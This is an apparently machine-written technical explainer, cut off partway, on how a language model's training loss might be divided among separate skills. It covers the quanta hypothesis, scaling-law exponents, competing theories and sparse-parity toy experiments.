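# Dividing language model loss into separate skills

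## What language model loss is and how it can be divided

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens may be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text by adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. Training reduces a number called the loss, which falls as those probabilities rise. The loss is an average over very different kinds of predictions, such as the second half of a surname, the answer to a sum, or what a jealous character does next. Researchers have tried to divide the loss, or its fall during training, among the separate skills behind those predictions.

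One such skill is modelling minds. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that next-word prediction leads models to infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of the people who wrote the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah at the AI company Anthropic, describes AI assistants as characters that models simulate with abilities learned this way. Measuring how much of the loss depends on working out what a writer or character believes, wants or feels would indicate how strongly training on text pushes a model toward modelling people, compared with learning grammar, facts and formatting.

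### From probabilities to a loss

The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, 1/256 gives 8 bits, and a probability of 1 gives zero loss. The loss does not depend on how the model spread the remaining probability over the wrong tokens. Machine learning papers more often use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

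The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the loss on the passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens. The mean loss is that sum divided by the number of tokens. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write the training objective as this average over all positions in all training passages.

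Mean loss per token depends on how the vocabulary splits the text, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Papers that compare different models therefore often report loss per byte, where one byte is one character of plain English text. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) converts nats per token to bits per byte by multiplying the loss by the number of tokens per byte and dividing by the natural logarithm of 2. Its text collection has about 0.293 tokens per byte with GPT-2's vocabulary, so a loss of 2 nats per token is roughly 0.85 bits per byte.

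Training also uses the gradient of the loss to determine which way to move each weight. For a given token, the gradient is a list with one number per weight, and each number is the rate at which the loss on that token would change as that weight increases. If a model had only two weights and a gradient of (3, −1), raising the first weight slightly would increase the loss and raising the second slightly would reduce it. A training step would therefore lower the first weight and raise the second by a third as much. In practice, each step uses the average gradient over a large batch of tokens. A researcher can also compute the gradient for one token at a time and compare tokens by their gradients, but a gradient only describes the effect of small changes to the current weights and doesn't show how the loss on that token fell earlier in training.

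### The part that no predictor can remove

Suppose a sentence stops just before a digit drawn in a lottery. The best possible predictor gives each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth. Its loss is 3.3 bits, and more training cannot reduce it. Ordinary prose is also unpredictable, though less so, because a writer could usually have continued in several ways.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, called this part the irreducible loss and the rest the reducible loss. They fitted curves to the losses of image, video and mathematics models. As the models grew, the loss fell toward a constant, and its distance from that constant shrank as a power of model size. They took the constant as an estimate of the randomness in the data, which assumes that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the data perfectly.

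The split itself needs no such assumption. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, state it as an identity:

mean loss = average of H(p) + average of KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the true distribution of the next token given the context, and q is the model's distribution. The entropy H(p) is the loss of a predictor that uses p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the additional loss from using q instead, and it is zero only when q equals p.

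The two terms are much harder to measure, because nobody has access to p. In 2020 Henighan and colleagues wrote that even the largest language models could not be used to estimate the entropy of natural language meaningfully. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues have since estimated it by fitting a single common floor to the losses of five model families on web pages from August 2026. They got 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The fit alone allowed floors up to 0.352, but they capped the range at the loss of the best model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, because the floor cannot be higher than a loss that some model has achieved. This model's reducible loss could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.074 nats per byte, or up to 22% of its total loss. Calculating a skill's share of a strong model's reducible loss thus means dividing by a number that may be close to zero.

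The irreducible loss depends on the context length as well as the body of text. A character's name may be easy to predict from the whole chapter but unpredictable when the context starts after the name last appeared. Cagnetta and colleagues measured this effect on AI-written short stories and Wikipedia articles, using the losses of well-trained models as upper bounds on the true entropy. In both collections, the lowest attainable loss fell roughly as a power of the number of preceding tokens.

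### Splitting the mean over groups of tokens

Mean loss can be divided exactly among groups of tokens. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 100 have a loss of 8 bits each and 900 have a loss of 1 bit each. The total loss is 800 + 900 = 1,700 bits, and the mean is 1.7 bits per token. The 100 high-loss tokens are a tenth of the text but account for 47% of the loss. In general, the mean loss is the sum, over groups, of each group's fraction of the tokens times its own mean loss. This holds exactly for any grouping that puts every token in exactly one group. Grouping tokens by whether they have an odd or even number of letters works as well as grouping them by part of speech, so an exact split is not evidence that the groups are meaningful.

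Loss on real text is lopsided in the same way. Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a set of openly released models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built to study how models change with size and training. The original suite has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). One model of each size trained on the Pile, Gao and colleagues' collection, and another on a copy without near-duplicate documents. Models trained on the same version processed about 300 billion tokens in the same order, and anyone can download 154 snapshots of each model, from before the first training step to the last. Researchers can therefore follow the loss on a single token in a document across model sizes and throughout training.

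Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured the loss on each of about 10 million tokens from the Pile's test set. They used the models named Pythia-70M to Pythia-6.9B, but give their sizes as 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters because they exclude embeddings, the tables that translate between tokens and the model's internal numbers. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. These tokens added little to the mean loss, which was dominated by tokens with losses between 5 and 10 bits.

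A skill's share of the loss depends on the mix of text used to measure it, so the makeup of the Pile matters to any such result. Gao and colleagues assembled its 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources. Filtered web pages make up 18% of the training weight, biomedical papers 14%, one large collection of fiction and nonfiction books 12%, computer code about 8% and American court opinions 6%. Film and television subtitles make up 1.6%, and emails from the energy company Enron 0.1%. Skills needed for fiction would presumably account for a larger share of the loss in a collection with more novels and fewer biomedical papers.

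The Pythia models are also weak by 2026 standards. On the recent web pages used by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, Pythia models with about 400 million parameters average a loss of 0.588 nats per byte, compared with 0.334 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. Experiments on Pythia will miss any skill that only stronger models acquire, however the loss is divided.

### Remaining loss, loss reduction and the gap between models

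A skill's "share of the loss" can mean its share of any of three quantities. The remaining loss is the loss the model still has. The loss reduction is how far the loss has fallen from a stated baseline, such as a predictor that ignores context and uses only the overall frequency of each word. The model gap is the difference in loss between two trained models, usually a smaller and a larger one. Each quantity can be divided exactly among groups of tokens, but a skill's share can differ greatly depending on which quantity is divided. The table continues the invented example, with made-up losses for a word-frequency baseline and a smaller model.

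| Bits per token | 900 easy tokens | 100 hard tokens | All 1,000 tokens | Share of the hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency baseline | 10 | 12 | 10.2 | 12% |
| Smaller model | 1.2 | 9 | 1.98 | 45% |
| Model studied (remaining loss) | 1 | 8 | 1.7 | 47% |
| Loss reduction from the baseline | 9 | 4 | 8.5 | 5% |
| Gap between the two models | 0.2 | 1 | 0.28 | 36% |

The same hundred tokens account for 47% of the remaining loss, 5% of the loss reduction from the baseline, and 36% of the gap between the model and the smaller one. A skill that the model has mastered shows up almost entirely in the loss reduction. Once a model reliably closes its brackets, the closing brackets add almost no loss, so a breakdown of the remaining loss would make the skill look worthless. The smaller model may well have mastered the skill too, and then the gap would not show it either. A large remaining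 loss may not reflect a missing skill if the tokens are unpredictable, like the lottery digit.

Loss reduction is the natural measure of how much a model gains from modelling minds, but its size depends on the baseline. A predictor that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, and much of the reduction from that baseline would come from learning which words are common. A word-frequency baseline, which predicts each token at its overall frequency, is easier to interpret. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that such a predictor is fully calibrated if its frequencies are right, meaning that tokens it gives a 2% probability come next 2% of the time. Its reducible loss then comes entirely from not using information in the context, so any improvement on it comes from using context.

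Loss reductions and gaps between models can also be measured without knowing the floor, because each is a difference between two losses on the same text and the floor cancels. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report a loss of 0.915 nats per byte for Pythia models with 14 million parameters (a size added after the original release). This is 0.327 nats per byte higher than the loss of the 400-million-parameter models, whatever the floor is. The gap as a share of the small models' reducible loss does depend on the floor, and ranges from 50% to 56% over the floor's estimated range.

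However, differences can be negative, because a larger model sometimes does worse on a particular token. If its total loss on a group of tokens were higher than the smaller model's, that group's share of the gap would be negative and the other shares would add up to more than 100%.

### Why skills are harder to separate than tokens

Tokens are easy to sort by position or spelling, but text has no labels for the skills that help predict it. Researchers have to infer those skills from the content of the passage or from the model's behaviour: when the loss on a token fell, what its gradient looks like, and what happens when they disable part of the network.

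Even with perfect labels, the loss would be hard to divide, because one token may depend on several skills. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. A plausible continuation has to be grammatical, fit what is generally known about vegetables, and fit the other beliefs of someone who thinks a rutabaga can feel. The single loss on the next token depends on all three.

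Suppose a model's loss on a token is 10 bits with neither of two skills, 6 bits with only the first, 7 bits with only the second, and 1 bit with both. Together the skills reduce the loss by 9 bits. The first skill reduces it by 4 bits if the model learns it before the second, and by 6 bits if the model learns it afterwards. Averaging over the two orders gives 5 bits to the first skill and 4 to the second, which add up to the full 9, but the choice to average is a convention. If the skills are instead redundant, so that either one alone would reduce the loss to 1 bit, then removing only one does not increase the loss. Adding up the increases from separate removals therefore gives zero for a pair of skills that together reduce the loss by 9 bits.

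Early evidence suggests that this is common in real text, which would make a clean division difficult. Michaud and colleagues propose that models learn skills in discrete units called quanta. They found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes instead of dropping once, which on their theory means that most tokens draw on more than one unit.

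## The theory that models learn skills in discrete units

As language models grow, their mean loss falls smoothly enough for researchers to forecast, but particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly. Michaud and colleagues proposed the quanta hypothesis to explain both facts. It holds that models learn skills in discrete units, called quanta. When a model learns a quantum, its loss drops suddenly on the tokens that need it, and averaging over millions of tokens turns these drops into a smooth curve. The name comes from Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks.

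If the hypothesis held in its simplest form, dividing the loss among skills would be easy in principle. Each skill's contribution to the loss reduction would be the fraction of tokens that use it times how much it lowers their loss. The mind-dependent share would be the sum of these products over the quanta that infer beliefs, wants and feelings, divided by the sum over all the quanta a model has learned. But nobody has a list of the quanta. The original argument for quanta was indirect. With a few assumptions, the hypothesis predicts the curve that mean loss follows as models and datasets grow.

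### The three hypotheses

Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible module inside the model that retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or supplies some other basic skill. Adding four-digit numbers is a plausible example, because memorising every sum would be very inefficient. They make three claims about quanta:

- Predicting text breaks down into an enumerable set of quanta. A model either has or has not learned each one, and its performance depends only on which ones it has.
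- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which gives them a natural order, the "Q Sequence". Well-trained models learn them in this order, so a larger model simply gets further along the sequence.
- The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law.

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law called Zipf's law. For example, the tenth most common word appears about ten times as often as the hundredth.

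The derivation also relies on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that every token is monogenic, meaning that its loss depends on whether the model has one particular quantum. The second is that the quanta are independent, so a model never needs one before it can learn another. Michaud and colleagues say the first assumption is probably unrealistic for language, and they suggest that a hierarchy of dependencies might describe the quanta better.

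### From use frequencies to a loss curve

Number the quanta from the most used to the least used. By the third hypothesis, the use frequency of quantum k is

p(k) = k^−(α+1) / Z

where α is a positive constant and Z is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose that learning any quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has a loss of a on the tokens whose quantum it knows and b on all the others, so

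mean loss = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + p(n+3) + …]

The sum in brackets is the fraction of tokens whose quantum the model still lacks. When n is large, an integral approximates this sum well, and the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^−α / α. Therefore

mean loss ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (αZ)

The constant a is the irreducible loss, and the reducible loss is proportional to n^−α. If α were 0.5, a model would have to learn four times as many quanta to halve its reducible loss.

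It seems unlikely that every skill lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount, so Michaud and colleagues tried other assumptions. In one version, a model that lacks a quantum gives the token a probability equal to its overall frequency, for a loss of −log p(k), and learning the quantum reduces this loss to zero. The reducible loss then approximately follows a power law, with a logarithmic correction.

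This flexibility helps the theory but makes the division of loss less certain. With α = 0.083, the value they measured for Pythia, the millionth quantum in the alternative version lowers the loss by 17.5 nats each time it is useful, and the first lowers it by 2.5. In the basic version, both lower it by the same amount. Rare skills therefore get a much larger share of the loss reduction in the alternative version. Both versions produce roughly power-law curves, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence for which division is right.

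### What an exponent of 0.083 implies

Michaud and colleagues obtained the exponent of 0.083 from six Pythia models. They left out the seventh and largest, which did not fit the trend. Their figure is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

Because the exponent is so small, n has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, to halve the reducible loss. The most common quantum would help on 8% of tokens, and the ten most common together on about a fifth. The first million would cover about 70% of tokens, leaving about 30% of the reducible loss. The millionth quantum would help on only about one token in 40 million.

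Most quanta would therefore be extremely narrow, but the theory doesn't specify how narrow any particular skill is. Working out what a character falsely believes might be a single quantum used in thousands of plots, which could be learned early. Or it might be thousands of quanta, each for one kind of situation, most of which would be learned late. The mean loss curve would look the same in both cases.

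### Exponents for model size and data

So far the curve depends on n, which nobody can count. Michaud and colleagues relate n to measurable quantities by asking what limits the number of quanta a model can learn.

One limit is the model's capacity. If each quantum takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for N/C of them. The reducible loss then falls as N^−α, with the same exponent as before.

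The other limit is data. Suppose a model can learn a quantum only if the training text contains at least τ tokens that use it. A text of D tokens contains about D × p(k) uses of quantum k, so the last quantum that the model can learn is the one for which D × p(n) = τ. Since p(n) is proportional to n^−(α+1), n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as

D^−α/(α+1)

For α = 0.083, the data exponent is about 0.077. Halving the reducible loss would take about 8,500 times as much data, compared with 4,200 times as many parameters, because each new quantum is rarer than the last and so takes more text to learn.

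This argument suits models trained on the same text many times, which are limited by the number of examples. A model trained on each token only once may instead be limited by the number of training steps. Michaud and colleagues assume that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is used, which gives the same exponent, α/(α+1), for training steps.

Marcus Hutter had published much of the data argument two years earlier, in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021). In his model, a learner acquires each of a discrete set of features the first time that feature appears in the training data. If feature frequencies follow Zipf's law, the average error falls as a power law, but individual runs vary widely because whether a rare feature has appeared yet depends on chance. Michaud and colleagues required many examples instead of one, which reduces this variation.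 They also added the argument about model size and applied the theory to real networks.

### Testing the predicted exponents

The theory predicts that the data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent, and by a definite amount. When Michaud and colleagues compared this prediction with published measurements in 2023, the results were too messy to support or contradict it. The best-known of these measurements came from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted losses to the formula

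mean loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the model DeepMind built with its help. E is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the costs of having a finite model and finite data. The original fit gave 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. The quanta theory would predict 0.25 for data, so the measurement fell somewhat closer to the theory than to a rule that the two exponents are equal.

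*Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024) removed that modest support. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a figure in the DeepMind paper and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their own fit gave exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. For a parameter exponent of 0.35, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.26, and it doesn't allow a data exponent higher than the parameter exponent.

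For the Pythia models, the theory's prediction is off in the other direction. Michaud and colleagues measured exponents between 0.037 and 0.06 for training steps, below the 0.077 predicted from an α of 0.083.

More recent fits are mixed. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted the Chinchilla law to transformers, the standard design for language models; recurrent networks, which update a fixed-size summary of the text as they process it; and hybrids of the two. They trained seven sizes of each, from 60 million to about 1 billion parameters, and measured every model at five amounts of training data.

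| Network | Parameter exponent | Data exponent the theory predicts | Data exponent fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.201 | 0.213 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.184 | 0.219 |
| Recurrent | 0.183 | 0.155 | 0.227 |

The transformer comes close to the prediction, but the recurrent network again has the larger exponent on data. None of the three is a precise test, because the confidence intervals were too wide for Merrill and colleagues to tell the architectures' exponents apart.

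The values also depend on how each study treats the floor, or irreducible loss. Michaud and colleagues fitted their 0.083 to the whole mean loss, while the Chinchilla law first subtracts an estimate of the floor. Subtracting a positive floor makes the remaining curve steeper and the exponent larger. With an exponent of 0.35 instead of 0.083, halving the reducible loss takes only seven times as many quanta, and less than 1% of the reducible loss is left after the first million. Uncertainty about the floor therefore makes the theory's account of how much remains to be learned uncertain too.

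The theory also doesn't account for the well-known finding that larger models learn more from the same text, and so reach a given loss after fewer tokens. In the derivation, parameters only limit how many quanta a model can hold. Two models that are both below that limit should learn the same quanta from the same data, because the threshold τ is the same for both. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The theory could accommodate the finding if τ fell with model size, but it doesn't explain why τ should fall or how fast.

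### A joint law for parameters and data

A real model faces both limits at once: n cannot exceed what its parameters can hold or what its training text can teach. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, turned this idea into a single formula, using the two limits as Michaud had restated them in an essay of January 2026, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*. With U for the number of distinct training tokens, the formula is

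mean loss = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

When data are unlimited, the second term inside the brackets vanishes and the loss falls with N as before. When parameters are unlimited, the first term vanishes and the data exponent is α/(1+α). The formula is a convenient interpolation between these limits. Xu and colleagues note that the theory determines the two limits but not the formula between them.

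They tested the formula on small models trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text, which may become common as computing power outgrows the supply of text. They trained five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on between 100 and 400 million distinct tokens, and tuned the training settings separately for each of the 20 combinations of model size and token count. Under the Chinchilla law, going from 100 to 400 million tokens should lower the loss by the same amount at every model size, because the law has separate terms for parameters and data. In the experiments, the larger models gained more from the extra text. Under the quanta theory, this would happen because a small model has no room for the rare skills that more text would teach it.

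Xu and colleagues compared four laws, including their own SoftQ law, a version of the quanta law with an extra constant for how sharply the bottleneck shifts between parameters and data. Another, from Muennighoff and colleagues' *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), modifies the Chinchilla law so that repeated text and surplus parameters count for progressively less. Xu and colleagues also fitted all four laws to a second set of experiments, by Kim and colleagues. The table gives each law's root-mean-square error, the typical size of its prediction errors.

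| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 models | Models with 400 million tokens, left out of the fit | Kim and colleagues' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta law thus fit the data better than both of its established rivals while using fewer constants, and it also better predicted the models left out of the fit. SoftQ did better than the quanta law in every comparison. A closer fit to the same data was expected, because SoftQ contains the quanta law as a special case, but its error on the left-out models was also less than half as large.

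The fitted constants give more reason for doubt than the errors. How often skills are used is supposed to depend on the text, and Xu and colleagues took their training text from a subset of web pages that Kim and colleagues had prepared. Yet the quanta law's α was 0.14 on one set of experiments and 0.50 on the other. Its irreducible loss went from 0.23 to 2.32, and fell to practically zero when the fit omitted the models trained on 400 million tokens. SoftQ reproduces the quanta law when its extra constant is 1, but the fitted value was 0.80 on the first set and 1.45 on the second. The results support the idea that parameters and data limit a shared quantity, but they are little help in measuring how often models use their skills, because different combinations of irreducible loss and exponent can fit such short stretches of curve.

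### Skills that some architectures cannot learn

Merrill and colleagues adapted the theory to address a different question. Their hybrid networks can in principle solve some formal problems, related to running computer code, that neither transformers nor the recurrent networks used in the hybrids can solve alone, but it was not obvious why this should help a model predict ordinary text.

Their explanation starts from the same list of discrete tasks, but assumes that any architecture can express only some of them. Each task is expressible with probability 1 − ε. A model may never learn an inexpressible task, or it may learn an approximation that takes more parameters and data. A more expressive architecture has a smaller ε, so it learns more tasks for the same budget. Because ε is the same for common and rare tasks, greater expressiveness should change the constants in the scaling law but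 not the exponents.

The results are compatible with this. Merrill and colleagues gave all three architectures the same exponents and compared the constant B, which measures how much limited data raises the loss. B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. They project that a 7-billion-parameter hybrid would need 1.7 times fewer tokens than a transformer of the same size to reach the same loss.

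The experiment does not test the discrete tasks themselves. Nobody counted them or measured ε separately, and any improvement that makes all learning proportionally more efficient would also lower B without changing the exponents. The comparison also departs from the original quanta model, which would pair a parameter exponent of 0.22 with a data exponent of 0.18, whereas Merrill and colleagues fixed both at 0.22.

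### Power laws without discrete skills

Several other theories predict similar curves, and most of them have no use for indivisible skills.

Sharma and Kaplan, in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), treat learning as approximating a smooth function. Real data have many measurable features, but they may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called a manifold. If a network divides a surface of d dimensions into N patches and fits a flat piece to each one, the width of a patch shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error of a flat piece grows with the square of the width, so if the loss grows with the square of the error, the loss falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.083 would then mean that text has about 48 dimensions. In this account, the model improves everywhere at once as the patches shrink, and it doesn't acquire any skill suddenly.

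Kernel theories come closer to the quanta picture. A kernel method makes predictions by comparing new examples with old ones, using a fixed measure of similarity. Everything it can learn is a weighted sum of fixed patterns, or modes, and it needs the least data for the strongest modes. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) wrote the error of such a method as a sum over its modes. If the strengths of the modes follow a power law, so does the total error. The calculation is nearly the same as adding up unlearned quanta, but a kernel method learns each mode gradually, and a mode need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a skill.

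Brill's percolation model, in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, allows for both discrete skills and a manifold. Percolation theory describes how random links between points join them into clusters. In Brill's model, the data form either one dominant low-dimensional manifold or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. The manifold leads to gradual approximation, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory, while the clusters act as quanta. In this model, whether language has discrete skills depends on the structure of the data. A power-law loss curve can't show which case holds, because both produce one.

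Another explanation relies on superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more features than they have dimensions. The directions that represent different features then overlap, which makes the features interfere with one another. The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so the interference halves when the width doubles. Liu, Liu and Gore argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that this can make the loss fall in inverse proportion to width, for a broad range of feature frequencies. In this regime, a small model already represents every feature and a larger one represents the same features with less interference, so counting learned and unlearned skills would not capture the improvement.

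Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) derive the loss curve from measurable statistics of text. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. More training data lets a model detect weaker correlations and so use longer contexts. Since the lowest attainable loss falls as a power of context length, the loss also falls as a power of the amount of data. They calculate the exponent from the rates at which correlation and attainable loss decline, without fitting any constant to the loss curve, and it matched the curves of models trained on short stories and Wikipedia. This is a harder test than any the quanta theory has passed on language, where the value of α comes from the same kind of curve that the theory is meant to explain.

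Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (*On the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws*, 2026) trained transformers to predict random walks on random graphs, sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The loss followed power laws even when the data had no power-law structure. A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence that the frequencies with which skills are used follow one.

### Why a smooth curve cannot show discreteness

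The quanta derivation itself gives the same exponent without discrete learning. Suppose that a model learns each skill gradually. When it reaches scale n, it has gained a fraction f(n/k) of the benefit of skill k, where f rises from 0 to 1 as n/k grows. The loss still to be removed is proportional to

∫ k^−(α+1) × [1 − f(n/k)] dk

Substituting k = nu turns this into

n^−α × ∫ u^−(α+1) × [1 − f(1/u)] du

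The second integral does not contain n, so if it is finite, it is a constant, and the loss falls as n^−α whatever the shape of f. The quanta theory is the special case in which f jumps from 0 to 1 when n reaches k. If every skill instead took a tenfold or a thousandfold increase in scale to develop, only the constant in front would change, so even a precise measurement of the exponent could not distinguish these cases.

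Jumps seem easier to look for in the loss curves of single tokens, but the hypothesis is compatible with both sudden and gradual improvement there. A sudden drop fits a monogenic token, which depends on one quantum, while a gradual decline fits a polygenic token, which depends on several. Benchmark scores can be explained in a similar way. A score that rises steadily may depend on quanta spread along the sequence, and one that leaps may depend on a single quantum or several close together. Michaud and colleagues wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Since gradual improvement seems typical, they wrote, it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth than to suppose that most tasks depend on many hidden jumps.

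In his January 2026 essay, Michaud acknowledged that no clean experiment could falsify the hypothesis. Its separate assumptions are easier to test. The simple model, which assumes independent quanta and a fixed threshold, makes definite predictions about exponents, and several of the measurements contradict it. The general idea of discrete skills can still hold without those two assumptions, but the formula for each skill's share of the loss is then lost.

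The theory makes one prediction that does not depend on the shape of the total curve. How often a skill is used should determine when a model learns it, so anyone who could estimate that frequency in advance could forecast when the skill will appear. Nobody knows how often each skill is used in ordinary text, but an experimenter can set the frequencies in an artificial task.

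## Toy tasks in which the skills are known in advance

Michaud and colleagues designed an artificial task, multitask sparse parity, to test whether a neural network behaves as the quanta theory predicts when its data consist of separate skills whose frequencies follow a power law.

### Building the task

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. In sparse parity, the answer is the parity of just a few bits in a long string, and the network must learn which ones from labeled examples. Multitask sparse parity combines many such problems. Each input starts with one control bit per subtask, and the only control bit set to 1 indicates which subtask applies. The rest of the input consists of random task bits. Each subtask has its own fixed set of task bit positions, and the right answer is the parity of the bits there.

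Suppose there are three subtasks and eight task bits, and the input is 010 10110010. The second control bit is on, so subtask 2 applies. If that subtask uses positions 1, 4 and 7, the relevant task bits are 1, 1 and 1, and the answer is 1. If the third control bit were on instead, and subtask 3 used positions 3, 4 and 6, the relevant bits would be 1, 1 and 0, and the answer would be 0.

The main published experiments used 500 subtasks, 100 task bits and three relevant bits per subtask. Control bit i was on with probability proportional to i^−(α+1), with α = 0.4. The most common subtask therefore made up about 35% of the inputs, and the rarest about one in 17,000. The networks had one layer of 10 to 500 neurons between input and output. Michaud and colleagues trained them with the Adam optimizer, which uses gradients to change the weights and adjusts the step size for each weight.

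Loss is easy to divide in this task because every input is monogenic, meaning that its loss depends on only one subtask. The loss on an input is 1 bit, the same as guessing, until the network learns the relevant subtask, and near zero afterwards. A network that has learned only two of the three relevant input bits still does no better than chance. Once a network has learned every subtask, each one's share of the total loss reduction equals the fraction of inputs that use it.

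### Sudden drops and a smooth mean

The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped sharply. Frequent subtasks generally dropped first. Because the drops came at different times, the mean loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. The same happened when Michaud and colleagues varied network size or the amount of data. Each subtask had a rough threshold below which networks failed and above which they succeeded. The results for network size were noisier, possibly because the random initial weights influence which subtasks a network learns.

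The exponents fit less well. For training steps, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. Rare subtasks were learned faster than expected, in time proportional to p^−0.81 instead of p^−1, where p is the frequency of use. That alone would raise the predicted exponent only to 0.35. The finite number of subtasks should also steepen the curve, because the derivation assumes there are always rarer skills left to learn, whereas here the loss reaches zero once all 500 subtasks are learned.

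The discrepancies varied with α. The exponent for network size was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. The exponent for data was much higher than predicted when α was small. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to recording each network's loss at its lowest point, before the network had learned every subtask it could. When they also counted subtasks learned after that point, the number of subtasks learned grew with the data roughly as predicted.

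These errors matter for anyone inferring skill frequencies from a loss curve. Applying the theory's formula to the measured exponent of 0.45 gives an α of 0.82, about twice the true value, even though the data satisfy the theory's main assumptions.

### Gradual progress beneath the plateau

Quanta are all-or-nothing by definition, but a network can change a lot while its loss stays flat. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on a single sparse parity problem. Most improved rapidly after a long plateau.

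Barak and colleagues showed that in some networks the gradient already differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits at the start of training, and that training gradually amplifies this difference. The evidence also suggests that training doesn't find the right bits by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million trials did. Learning time also depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on which random examples the network saw afterwards, and the weights moved steadily throughout the plateau.

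They could solve the equations for an idealised network that multiplies several weighted sums together. For a three-bit parity, each relevant weight w grows at a rate equal to its own square. If it starts at 1, then

w(t) = 1 / (1 − t)

in suitable units of time. The weight reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. The network's answers stay close to chance until the relevant weights outweigh the combined effect of the many irrelevant ones, so almost all the visible improvement comes at the end. Barak and colleagues proved that, for long inputs, this network spends nearly all its training time with an error rate of at least 49%, when guessing would give 50%.

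"Discrete" may therefore describe the loss on a skill but not the state of the network. This matters little for dividing the loss reduction, because a partly learned skill that does not yet improve predictions contributes nothing to that reduction. It is more of a problem for methods that search for quanta inside a model, since they may find skills at every stage of learning.

Even the sharp drop depends on the network as well as the skill. When Barak and colleagues trained their wider networks on the same task with a polynomial activation function instead of the usual one, the error fell steadily from the start, with no plateau.

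### Solving the independent case exactly

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, simplified multitask sparse parity until they could write down the whole course of learning. Their model starts with a ready-made function for each subtask that computes the correct parity, and only has to learn how strongly to use each one. That strength is the product of two weights, which imitates two successive layers of a network. No input involves more than one subtask, so the skills do not interfere and each has its own equation. If every skill starts at a fraction r₀ of its full strength, then after time t skill k has reached the fraction

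r(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1) × e^(−c·p(k)·t))

where p(k) is its use frequency and c is a constant that includes the learning rate. The curve is S-shaped. Frequency and time appear only as a product, so a skill that is half as common follows the same curve at half the speed.

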